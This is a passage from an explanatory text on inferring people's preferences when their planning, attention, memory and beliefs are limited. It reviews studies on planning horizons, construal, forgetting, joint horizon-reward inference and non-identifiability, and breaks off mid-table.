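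Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, or mistaking chance features of a small sample for real patterns. They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, which is to take the biggest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises, and near γ = 1 it reaches at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies that could be optimal, the more likely it is that a bad one will look best by luck.

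They also prove a limit on how much the planner can lose compared with the best possible policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × R_max + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √( log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

R_max is the largest possible reward, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, and n is how many times the planner has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from planning over a short horizon, which vanishes as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from the planner's limited experience, which grows with γ and shrinks as n increases. An intermediate γ is usually best, and the best γ rises as the planner learns more.

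The formula gives a weak numerical guarantee. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, it guarantees only that the loss from short-sightedness alone is at most 98 times R_max, when the largest possible loss is 100 times R_max. The simulations are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of experience in each. They judged the plans with γ_eval = 0.99, but the best γ for planning averaged less than 0.65 at every amount of experience, rising as the planner got more data.

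They found the same pattern when they directly limited the number of steps planned ahead. A program that knew the rules of a rock-collecting game, but could only sample possible futures, did best when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead. The best number of steps increased as the program sampled more futures per move, from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

This trade-off also affects recent AI planners. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict its surroundings, uses those predictions to plan, and replans after each real observation. On four control tasks, it did best when it planned between 6 and 14 steps ahead. When it planned 20 steps ahead, its scores on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at its normal setting of six steps, because errors in the predictions built up.

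Even a planner with an accurate model may lose little by using a short horizon. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies features of the rewards and of the way actions change the world that limit this loss.

Poor foresight can make a perfectly patient person look impatient. Suppose someone forecasts how much they will enjoy a reward, and the variance of their forecast error grows in proportion to the delay t. A sensible forecaster gives a noisier forecast less weight and relies more on what rewards are usually like. If rewards are usually worth about zero and errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate multiplies the forecast by 1/(1 + at), where a is the variance added per step divided by the variance of rewards in general. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting. But this person sees no temptation to guard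 against, so they wouldn't take Beth's detour. An observer who treats the discounting as a matter of taste would also miss that better information could remove it.

All these results concern ideal or artificial planners, so they show that a short horizon can be a good strategy without showing that people use one. But they give a reason to doubt that each person has a single fixed h. If horizons reflect knowledge, someone should look further ahead in their own kitchen than in a stranger's. Jacob and colleagues estimate both the amount of planning and the person's goals from behaviour, rather than fixing the amount of planning in advance.

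### Steps ahead and levels of reasoning about others

Psychologists and AI researchers also use "depth" for how many layers of thought about other people someone can manage, as in "she thinks that I think that she will go". This is a separate ability from looking many steps ahead. In the online book's example, Alice and Bob want to meet but can't contact each other. Each would go by habit to the popular one of two bars 55% of the time.

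If Alice wants to end up where Bob is and takes his habits into account, the probability that she chooses the popular bar rises to about 60%. It rises to about 69% if she also considers that Bob is thinking about her in the same way, and to about 98% with ten rounds of this reasoning. But each of them makes only one choice, so a planning horizon of one step is enough in every case.

The corridor is the reverse case, because looking five steps ahead there doesn't require predicting what anyone else will do. Games such as chess and tic-tac-toe require both, since a player who looks several moves ahead has to predict the opponent's replies. A player who misses a trap may have stopped calculating too early, or may have looked far enough but expected a weaker reply.

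## The case for modelling limited vision, attention and memory

A person can plan far enough ahead and still choose badly because the facts they plan with are incomplete or wrong. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) argue in *More Than Irrational* that this causes a significant amount of apparently irrational behaviour. Their example is someone who looks for a mislaid phone in several unlikely places. The search looks foolish to anyone who saw where the phone went, but it makes sense given what the person remembers. An observer who takes this view models the person's beliefs and assumes that they plan well given those beliefs.

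Researchers describe such problems as *partially observable* Markov decision processes. The person receives only observations that depend on the state of the world. They use these to form a *belief*, which gives each possible state a probability, and choose actions that are good according to that belief. A narrow view, selective attention, a poor memory or a mistaken idea of how things work can each distort the belief.

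### Fields of view

On a grid, the simplest model of limited vision is a field of view of radius r. Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior*, use one for simulated people escaping a fire in a city. A person at x sees the set of cells

F(x) = { y : max(|x₁ − y₁|, |x₂ − y₂|) ≤ r, and y is open to view }

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the horizontal and vertical coordinates. With r = 3 this is a square of seven by seven cells, minus the insides of other people's buildings. Smoke reduces r. The simulated person also remembers every cell seen so far, so their map at time t is the union of F(x) over all the places they have been. Mendoza and colleagues had no step-by-step records of real evacuees to test the model against.

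In the corridor, someone with r = 3 can see the snack two steps to the left but not the restaurant five steps to the right. If they assume the part they can't see is empty, they go left, like someone with a planning horizon of three steps.

The two people behave differently once they have a memory of the restaurant. Suppose the restaurant is worth 8. The next day, both people come in from the right, pass the restaurant before it opens, and reach the same starting point at lunchtime. The person with the three-step view still can't see the restaurant but remembers it, and turns right. The person with the three-step horizon may remember it equally well but doesn't plan that far ahead, so they go left again. The first person only needed information, but the second needs help with planning.

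To predict what someone with a limited field of view will do, a model must also specify what they expect in the places they can't see. Suppose the person thinks there is a 10% chance of a restaurant worth 8 five steps to the right. Walking two steps to the right would bring the spot into view, and if it was empty they would walk four steps back to the snack. Going to look is worthwhile if each step reduces their reward by less than about 0.15. An observer who assumed the person could see the whole corridor would count the trip as a mistake if the spot was empty.

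A robot usually doesn't know how much a person can see. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, estimate it with Bayes' rule. They model a person's view as a cone that turns with the person's heading, and the robot updates the probability of each possible viewing angle v after every action a:

P(v | a, history) ∝ P(a | history, v) × P(v | history)

A driver who pulls out in front of a fast car might be in a hurry or might not have seen it. Fu and colleagues found that inferring someone's vision is closely linked to inferring their task, and that a robot that doesn't consider both together can attribute an action to the wrong cause.

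Their robot uses its estimate of a person's viewing angle to move into or out of their view. In a study of 12 people, participants completed over three times as many cooking subtasks when the robot helped within their view. In a driving game, they had fewer collisions when the other cars moved to stay out of their view. These results support taking vision into account, although they are only indirect evidence that the robot estimated viewing angles correctly.

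### Attending to part of what is in view

People also overlook things that are in front of them, and sometimes this is sensible. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a *construal*, a simplified version of the situation that contains only some of its objects. Their theory, *value-guided construal*, scores each construal c by its *value of representation*:

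VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan for the simplified situation, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real one, and |c| is the number of objects the person has to keep in mind.

A driver wants to overtake a car while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked by the road. Suppose a plan that considers all three cars scores 90, and so does a plan that ignores the parked car, because that car makes no difference. A plan that considers only the car ahead scores 40 because it risks a crash. After subtracting 1 for each car considered, the scores are 87, 88 and 39, so the driver should ignore the parked car and watch the other two.

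Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes in which every obstacle was visible. In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated twelve mazes with seven movable obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each one. The theory predicted these ratings. Because people might simply remember whatever they passed, the researchers designed further mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. The theory also predicted which obstacles people could recall in those mazes.

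Two control groups answered the same questions without planning anything. One looked at the maze patterns during an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. Ho and colleagues accounted for what these groups remembered, and the theory still helped explain the planners' memories. The researchers also compared it with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and several rival accounts of planning. On each of their nine measures, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit the most or second most.

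It is less clear how people find a good construal. Ho and colleagues computed their predictions by planning with every possible subset of obstacles, which means 128 plans for seven obstacles, but they don't suggest that people do this. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that trying every subset takes more work than planning once with every obstacle included. In their alternative, a person imagines moving along a route, looks just ahead of the imagined position, adds any obstacle in the way to the construal, and gradually forgets obstacles that no longer matter.

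Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data. In two of the experiments, the obstacles were hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with how often people uncovered each obstacle, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. On a memory test, the two models' correlations were close, at 0.95 and 0.93.

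Under value-guided construal, an observer could largely predict what someone notices from the layout and the goal. The just-in-time model makes this harder, because two people with the same goal and abilities can notice different obstacles if they happen to imagine different routes first.

### Inferring what a driver ignores

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* runs value-guided construal backwards, to work out from people's actions what they tend to overlook. Banerjee and colleagues first add habits of attention to the theory. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice by default, while someone from southern California may not. The probability of a construal C becomes

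P(C) ∝ exp( VOR(C) + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C) )

where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the construal and λᵢ is the person's bias towards noticing that type. A negative λ for ice is a tendency to ignore it.

Suppose considering an ice patch improves a driver's score by 5. With no bias, the driver considers the patch more than 99% of the time. With a bias of λ = −10, this falls to less than 1%. If slipping there could mean hitting a parked car, so that considering the patch improves the score by 30, a driver with λ = −10 almost always considers it. Only a much stronger bias would make them miss it.

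The observer doesn't see the construal, so they have to average over all of them:

P(path | λ) = Σ P(path | C) × P(C | λ), summed over every construal C

They then choose the λ values that make the observed paths most probable.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this method on a grid where a car earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone or 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 drives by each across 25 layouts. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their behaviour.

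The driver whose behaviour standard IRL failed to reproduce tended to overlook ice and crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often. The best-fitting IRL model, which assumed that the driver saw everything, visited the first patch but largely avoided the second, and sometimes never reached the goal.

To test the method in more realistic traffic, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a trained program drove the main car and could see only one other vehicle at a time. Three biases influenced which vehicle it saw, based on the vehicle's position relative to the car's heading, its direction of travel, and whether the two were approaching each other. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers and needed about 12 minutes of driving from each.

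The method inferred biases only from simulated drivers, using the same model that had generated their behaviour. The results show that driving can reveal attention biases if the model is right, but they don't test whether it is right about people. The method also assumed that each driver settled on one construal at the start of a drive, and that the observer already knew the rewards. The paper left inferring preferences and attention together for later work.

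### Forgetting

Zhu and colleagues model a person who notices everything relevant but may forget it, and they test the model in a T-shaped maze. The simulated person starts in a corridor, can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, and then has to go to whichever arm of the T contains the same object. The person can see only adjacent cells and earns more for finishing sooner.

At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability m of disappearing. The person forms a belief by applying Bayes' rule to the remaining sightings, and then acts well according to that belief. Losing a sighting can therefore change what they believe even if nothing in the maze has changed. With m = 0.4, a single sighting has about a 22% chance of surviving three steps. If the person looks on three steps in a row, the chance that at least one sighting remains three steps after the last look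 rises to about 37%.

The simulated people learned to work around their own memories:

| Chance of forgetting per step (m) | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks once and goes straight to the correct arm |
| 0.4 | Spends longer looking at the object |
| 0.7 | Sets off, forgets, and goes back to check |
| 1 | Skips the room and guesses |

An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the person with m = 0.7 likes the room, or that the person with m = 1 doesn't care which arm they reach.

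Zhu and colleagues estimate m while the person is still acting. Their program keeps a set of guesses about m and, for each one, many guesses about what the person currently remembers. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was more probable. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible combination of lost and surviving memories, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with time.

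With eleven possible values of m from 0 to 1, the average estimate after 100 steps was within 0.01 of the true value. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the program at first rated 0.4 and 0.6 about equally likely, because both lead to similar actions, and needed more steps to distinguish them.

They then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them what to do for a larger one. It rarely intervened when m was 0.3 or less. It gave more help, including reminders, when m was between 0.4 and 0.8. From 0.9 upwards it relied more on direct instructions, since the person would probably forget a reminder at once. The assistant was always given the correct arm, so it never had to work out what the person wanted. The experiment had no human participants, and the program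 was given the rules of the maze and the form that forgetting took.

### False beliefs about how things work

In Evans and colleagues' example, the person was wrong about a single fact, whether the noodle shop was open. People can also be wrong about what their own actions will do, as when a driver brakes too late on ice. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that such a person acts almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. They then infer which rules the person imagines the world follows by finding those that best explain the person's actions.

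The method requires a known reward function during training and examples of several different tasks. With only one task, the absurd belief that any action leads to the goal would always explain the person's behaviour. That belief can't explain why the same person acts differently when the goal moves.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine tasks put the flags in a different place. Players crashed often, and their actions suited a slower version of the game better. The assistant used that slower version to predict where a player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that place in the real game.

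With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. These results are stronger evidence than a simulation could give, but they don't prove that players believed the game was slower. Slow reactions might produce similar play, and nobody can check the inferred belief against what players actually believed.

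In *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020), the assistant changed what people saw rather than their actions. It learned how a person turns observations into beliefs, and chose the observation that would bring their belief closest to its own. Twelve people tried it on four tasks. In one, they moved around a small grid without seeing their own position, which they had to work out from a map and a message naming one object in front of them. The map omitted some objects. From people's movements, the assistant learned that messages about those objects didn't help them, and it began to mention only objects that were on the map and appeared in just one place. People then reached their goals faster than without its help. They always used the trained assistant last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

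In another task, Lunar Lander players tended to land at an angle, apparently because they underestimated small tilts. The assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt shown on the indicator, and players kept the craft more level. The assistant had to know people's goals during training, but not while helping them. The same technique could create false beliefs, since the assistant chooses what the person will come to think.

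### Too many unknowns

The main difficulty with all these models is that the observer now has to infer what the person believed as well as what they wanted. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes models in which a person first decides how much attention to pay, weighing its benefits against its costs, and then acts on what they perceived. The observer sees only a mixture:

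π(a|s) = Σ α(s′|s) π(a|s′), summed over every perceived state s′

Here α(s′|s) is the probability that the person perceives s′ when the true state is s.

Suppose someone turns right in the corridor on 30% of days, and their choices follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1. They might always notice the restaurant and value it at about 1.15, slightly less than the snack. Or they might value it at 8 but notice it only about one day in five. Observing more ordinary days will not distinguish these explanations, but an assistant should bring the snack in the first case and the restaurant meal in the second.

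In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) write that inferring both a reward function and someone's internal model of the world is generally an ill-posed problem. They made it solvable by assuming they knew the general form of the task, which left only a few numbers to estimate. Reddy and colleagues found a similar difficulty in a simulated grid world, where an existing method that learned rewards and beliefs at the same time beat a random policy but did much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards.

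Other kinds of data can help. If someone points out the restaurant every day, the person who values it at 1.15 will still turn right on 30% of days, while the person who values it at 8 will do so almost every time. A robot can also watch where people look. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes one that uses a person's location, gaze direction and approximate field of view to work out which objects they could have seen, and fills in a likely path for periods when it couldn't see the person. But people don't always notice what is in view. In Ho and colleagues' first mazes, every obstacle was in plain view, yet people reported being barely aware of some of them.

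## How planning limits and preferences are estimated together

An observer who doesn't know how far ahead someone plans can infer the planning horizon and the preferences together from the same behaviour. Bayes' rule works as before, except that each candidate explanation now pairs a horizon with something the person might want.

### A worked example in the corridor

Suppose the observer knows that the person in the corridor looks either three or six steps ahead, and that the restaurant is worth either 1 or 10 to them. The observer initially gives each of the four combinations of h and θ a probability of 0.25. The person goes in whichever direction looks better within their horizon, but errs 10% of the time. The snack is worth 2 and is always two steps to the left.

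On the first day, the restaurant is five steps to the right and the person goes left. Someone with h = 3 would go left whether θ was 1 or 10, because the restaurant is out of range. Someone with h = 6 and θ = 1 would also go left, because they prefer the snack. The probability of a left turn is 0.9 for each of these three pairs. Someone with h = 6 and θ = 10 would go left only by mistake, so the probability for that pair is 0.1.

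Multiplying the starting probabilities by these figures gives 0.225 for each of the first three pairs and 0.025 for the last. The observer divides each result by their sum, 0.7, so that they add up to 1. The first three pairs then have a probability of about 0.32 each, and the last has about 0.04. The probability that θ = 10 has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.36.

On the second day, the restaurant is only three steps to the right and the person goes right. It is now within range for both horizons, so only θ matters. Going right has a probability of 0.9 if θ = 10 and 0.1 if θ = 1. The observer multiplies and rescales once more:

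| Pair | At the start | Chance of day 1 (left) | After day 1 | Chance of day 2 (right) | After day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 3, θ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| h = 3, θ = 10 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| h = 6, θ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| h = 6, θ = 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

The observer ends up fairly confident that the person looks three steps ahead and loves the restaurant. Adding the two rows with θ = 10 gives a probability of 0.83 that the restaurant is worth 10.

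An observer who fixes h = 6 has to treat one of the two choices as a mistake. If θ = 1, the right turn was a mistake, and if θ = 10, the left turn was. Both mistakes are equally likely, so this observer ends at 0.5 and learns nothing about θ. After two more days with the same choices, the observer who infers both h and θ rises to 0.98, while the one who fixed h = 6 is still at 0.5.

The method worked here because the restaurant was at a different distance in each situation. If it were always five steps away and the person kept going left, the observer would soon rule out the pair with h = 6 and θ = 10, but the other three pairs would always remain equally likely. If it were always three steps away and the person kept going right, the observer would become sure that θ = 10 but would learn nothing about h. With both distances, the observer can use the choices at three steps to learn what the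 person wants, and then the choices at five steps to learn how far ahead the person looks.

Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, measured how much the choice of situation affects an observer's ability to infer how far ahead a person plans. They used a simulated version of Mouselab-MDP, a laboratory task in which people click on the points of a branching tree to uncover the rewards there and then choose a path. Their simulated people looked one, two or three steps ahead. In a tree two steps deep, all three kinds behaved alike, and the observer's best guess about the horizon was right a third of the time, which is chance. The best guess was right 60% of the time in trees three steps deep and 72% in trees six steps deep.

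In another test, the observer had to infer both the horizon and how many uncovered rewards the person could remember, from six possible combinations. The observer's best guess was right 17% of the time in the shallowest tree, again no better than chance, and 88% in a tree five steps deep. The observer already knew what every reward was worth to the simulated people, so these tests show only that varied situations help to recover limits.

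Preferences are harder to infer when the limits are unknown too. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider several people who share one reward function but have different discount factors, which the observer doesn't know. More reward functions fit their behaviour than if the discount factors were known. The researchers developed two algorithms that learn the shared reward function together with each person's discount factor. The corridor example avoided most of this difficulty by allowing only two values for each unknown. With more possible values, some explanations may fit equally well however varied the situations are.

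### Adding up over planning budgets

People don't always think equally hard, so Jacob and colleagues let the amount of planning vary from one action to the next. In their *latent inference budget model*, a person draws an inference budget b before each action, and b sets how long their planning runs. The observer never sees the budget, and so adds up over every value it might have had:

P(a|s) = Σ P(b|person) × π(a|s; R, b), summed over every budget b

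R is the reward function, and P(b|person) is how often this person plans with budget b. Suppose someone with θ = 10 looks three steps ahead on 70% of days and six steps ahead on the other 30%. When the restaurant is five steps away, they go left with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. To fit the model, a computer adjusts R and the budget probabilities together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

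Planning separately for every possible budget could take a long time. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. Value iteration can work this way because each round extends the horizon by one step. Separate runs for every budget from 1 to 20 would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 rounds, but a single run of 20 rounds produces all twenty answers along the way.

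Jacob and colleagues tested the model on simulated mazes, a colour-naming game and chess. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for their model and a comparison model. For the mazes and the colour game, the comparison model is a Boltzmann model with a fitted β. For chess, it is a search model with a fitted setting for how heavily players rely on their first instinct about a move. In the two tasks with human players, the colour game and chess, both models used settings estimated separately for each group of players or rounds.

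| Task | Budget model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated agents | 44 | 20 |
| Colour game, grouped by players' skill | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colour game, grouped by difficulty | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | 44.17 | 43.77 |
| Chess, grouped by opponent's rating | 44.17 | 43.84 |
| Chess, grouped by time allowed | 44.15 | 43.61 |

Each maze had five exits, and the agents had a different reward for each exit. Each agent had a budget of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves to look ahead, and it used a rough formula based on the exits' rewards and distances to judge the positions it could reach. The observer knew the formula but neither the rewards nor the budgets. The budget model recovered all five budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's fitted β did not differ significantly between an agent that looked one move ahead and one that looked 20 moves ahead.

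Jacob and colleagues generated the test data from the budget model's own assumptions, which made the test easy, but more than half of the model's predictions were still wrong. They suggest that the errors came entirely from the rewards the model inferred, because it had recovered the budgets so well. If so, an observer can estimate someone's limits accurately and still be fairly wrong about what they want.

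The colour game used an existing dataset of 46,994 rounds played by pairs of people. A speaker sees three colours and describes one, and a listener has to pick it out. The models' task was to infer the speaker's target from the description. In this game, the budget is the number of times the speaker and listener reason about each other, rather than how far they look ahead. For example, a speaker might call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is a better match for "purple".

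The budget model was barely ahead when players were grouped by skill. When rounds were grouped by difficulty, it did worse than both the Boltzmann model and a model that took every description literally, which scored 83.3%. In a further test of predicting which colour the listener would pick, the budget model was ahead by 0.8 percentage points with players grouped by skill and behind by 0.6 with rounds grouped by difficulty.

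In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The 0.40-percentage-point advantage in the first chess row is about 48 more correct predictions out of 12,040 moves. Copying human moves without any search already scored 42.06%, so neither model added much. The chess test also couldn't show whether the method infers preferences, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wants to win and trained a network to judge positions before estimating any budgets.

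The inferred budgets are better evidence for the model than its predictions are. They were larger for stronger chess players, for games against stronger opponents, and for games with more time (from under 30 seconds to 25 minutes or more). The only information the model had about these groups was which games belonged together, and nothing in it required the budgets to rise in this order. In the colour game, the model inferred that the weakest players always spoke literally, while stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener. The rival chess model showed a similar but weaker pattern, in which stronger players relied less on their first instinct.

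### Inferring a goal while the person is still acting

An assistant needs to know someone's goal while there is still time to help. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method in which an observer updates its beliefs about a person's goal after every move. The method assumes that the person makes part of a plan, carries it out, and then plans again.

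The person plans by exploring possible future states, usually starting with the most promising. They judge each state by adding the distance covered so far to a rough guess of the distance left to the goal. They stop searching after a random number of states and head for a promising one they have found. They search again when they get there, or earlier if something unexpected happens.

The random number is the search budget. In the main experiments, the person had a 5% chance of losing patience after each state and gave up the second time this happened, which allowed roughly 40 states on average. Very short and very long searches are unlikely. The rough guess of the remaining distance lets the person head towards a goal far beyond anything they have explored, which they couldn't do with a strict horizon of h steps.

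Like Zhu and colleagues' program for estimating forgetfulness, the observer keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan for reaching it, and reweights them as the person acts. It extends a guessed plan only when the person reaches its end, so it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every possible goal.

One of the test puzzles is a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and keys that work only once. A simulated agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, instead of first collecting two more, and can then never reach the gem. The method still infers that the agent wants the blue gem, because an agent with a small search budget could easily make that mistake.

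A model of full planning with random slips has trouble with such failures. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar maze in which an agent wants the red gem and locks itself out in the same way. When the agent opened the first door, people watching became confident that it wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

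Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the Boltzmann model in four kinds of puzzle. One version sampled states at random to calculate its plans. The gem mazes had too many states for this to work, and it did no better than chance there. The other version was given the agent's whole path in advance, so it could concentrate its calculations on the states along that path. No real assistant could have this information, but this version is a fairer test of how well noise explains the behaviour.

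After a quarter of the path in the gem mazes, the search-budget method ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann model that had seen the path in advance. After three quarters, the search-budget method was still at 74%, but the Boltzmann model had reached 80%. The Boltzmann model was also ahead at that point in the other three kinds of puzzle. These results support modelling the search mainly because it can identify goals earlier in most of the puzzles, and with far less computation than the version that sampled at random (0.86 seconds per step in the gem mazes, compared with 154 seconds).

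The simulated agents either planned perfectly or followed the method's own account of planning, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had five people solve 30 puzzles each in two of the domains. Three quarters of the way through, the method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% of the time in a game about stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. A wrong assumption about how people judge distance could reduce accuracy more. In the block game, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when simulated agents judged distance more crudely than the observer assumed, although this was partly because such agents behave very erratically.

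The method's inferences also resemble those of human observers. Eight people judged the goals behind ten paths, and their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the method's and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann model that had seen the paths. Alanqary and colleagues repeated the comparison in the gem mazes with 16 paths and 18 people and found a correlation of 0.87.

In that follow-up, the simulated agent could also slip while carrying out a good plan. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house has probably just slipped, but someone who gets as far as the bus stop has probably failed to plan. The full model matched people's judgements best overall and on paths with bad plans. On paths with only slips, models that combined full planning with random errors did slightly better. This gives an observer reason to model both kinds of error.

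### Estimating what planning costs a person

The methods described so far infer someone's planning from their actions. Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020), in *Measuring the costs of planning*, instead apply Bayesian IRL to the planning itself. They infer how unpleasant or tiring a person finds looking ahead from what that person chooses to look at. Felso (2024) presents a fuller version of the method in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs*.

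Participants in this research play a version of Mouselab-MDP in which a spider crosses a web and collects the reward at each point it passes. Before moving the spider, they can pay one game dollar per click to uncover rewards. Points one step away are worth between −4 and 4, while those three steps away are worth −48, −24, 24 or 48. The best strategy is to check the outermost points first, but many people look at the nearest ones or don't look at all.

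The model explains this with five possible costs on top of the fee. One applies to every click, and another grows with the distance the cursor has to travel. Two more apply to looking at points out of order, one for the order forwards from the start and the other for the order backwards from the end. The last is the *depth cost*, a weight w multiplied by the number of steps ahead that the point lies. The person is more likely to make a click when its expected improvement to their choice, minus its cost, is larger.

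Suppose the depth cost is the only cost and the person hasn't uncovered anything yet, so every path is worth zero on average. If they uncover an outermost point, half the time it will be positive, with an average value of 36, and they can take that path. Otherwise they can take another path, so the click is worth 18 on average. An outermost point is three steps ahead, so the depth cost is 15 if w = 5 and 30 if w = 10. The person therefore looks if w = 5 but not if w = 10, even though they would be equally glad to win the 48 in either case.

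Felso estimates the costs by trying all 31,104 combinations of six values for each of the five weights and four levels of randomness, then choosing the combination that makes the person's clicks most probable. In data from 122 people, the model with all five costs fitted the group as a whole best. For individuals, simpler models usually fitted better, and the full model was best for only about 1% of participants. When Felso simulated clicks from these rival models, the method often failed to identify which model had produced the data, which is a reason not to read too much into any one of the five weights.

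To check the method against known costs, Felso had 335 people play a version in which they had to wait after each click. In one condition, the wait was 7 seconds for the nearest points and 17 seconds for the furthest. Felso then tested whether the method could distinguish people given a high cost from those given a low one. Guessing would score 50%, and the method scored 70% for the depth cost and 51% for the flat cost of each click. The second result may be due to the experiment, because people with a higher flat cost didn't click noticeably less than those with a lower one.

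A score of 70% is enough to roughly separate people who find it easy to look ahead from those who find it hard, but not to measure one person precisely. The difficulty in this test was also a delay that Felso had imposed, and people may respond differently to mental effort. In a later study, estimates of how hard people found it to look ahead didn't predict their answers to questionnaires about their planning, life satisfaction or psychiatric symptoms.

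The method requires knowing how much each reward is worth to the person, which is easy to arrange when everyone is playing for points. An observer who doesn't know this could explain a missing click either by saying that looking ahead takes too much effort for that person or by saying that they don't care much about what they would find.

### Drivers whose horizon changes

In *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, Ozkan and Ma (2022) estimated a driver's changing planning horizon and preferences together. One person drove behind another car in a simulator, through nine traffic scenarios repeated 30 times each. The driver's preferences were weights on goals such as accelerating smoothly, staying near the speed limit and keeping a safe gap.

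Ozkan and Ma divided each drive into 12-second segments and assumed the driver was planning 2, 3 or 4 seconds ahead in each. For every segment, they fitted the weights three times, once with each horizon, and chose the horizon and weights whose predicted driving was closest to the real driving on these features. They then calculated each horizon's probability from how often they chose it.

To predict new driving, the model draws a horizon and a set of weights at random from the values it has learned. It plans that far ahead, then replans at the next moment. On drives that Ozkan and Ma had held back, its typical error was 1.28 metres per second for speed and 0.51 metres per second squared for acceleration. Kim and colleagues instead learn which horizons people tend to use in which states, along with one reward function for all horizons.

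The horizons selected most often differed between traffic scenarios, and Ozkan and Ma concluded that the driver's mental resources varied over time. Their evidence is weak. They didn't report how well a model with a single fixed horizon would have predicted the same drives. In a segment they show in detail, all three horizons produced speeds close to the driver's real ones after the weights had adjusted, so a different horizon with different preferences could explain much the same driving.

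## Can preferences be told apart from planning limits?

Several planning horizons, each paired with different preferences, could explain the behavior of Ozkan and Ma's driver. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this problem is general, and that even knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation isn't enough to work out what the person wants.

### Any behaviour fits any preferences

The argument models a person as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p. The pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

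Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any behaviour perfectly and tell an observer nothing useful:

| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of a left turn in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person wanted to turn left |
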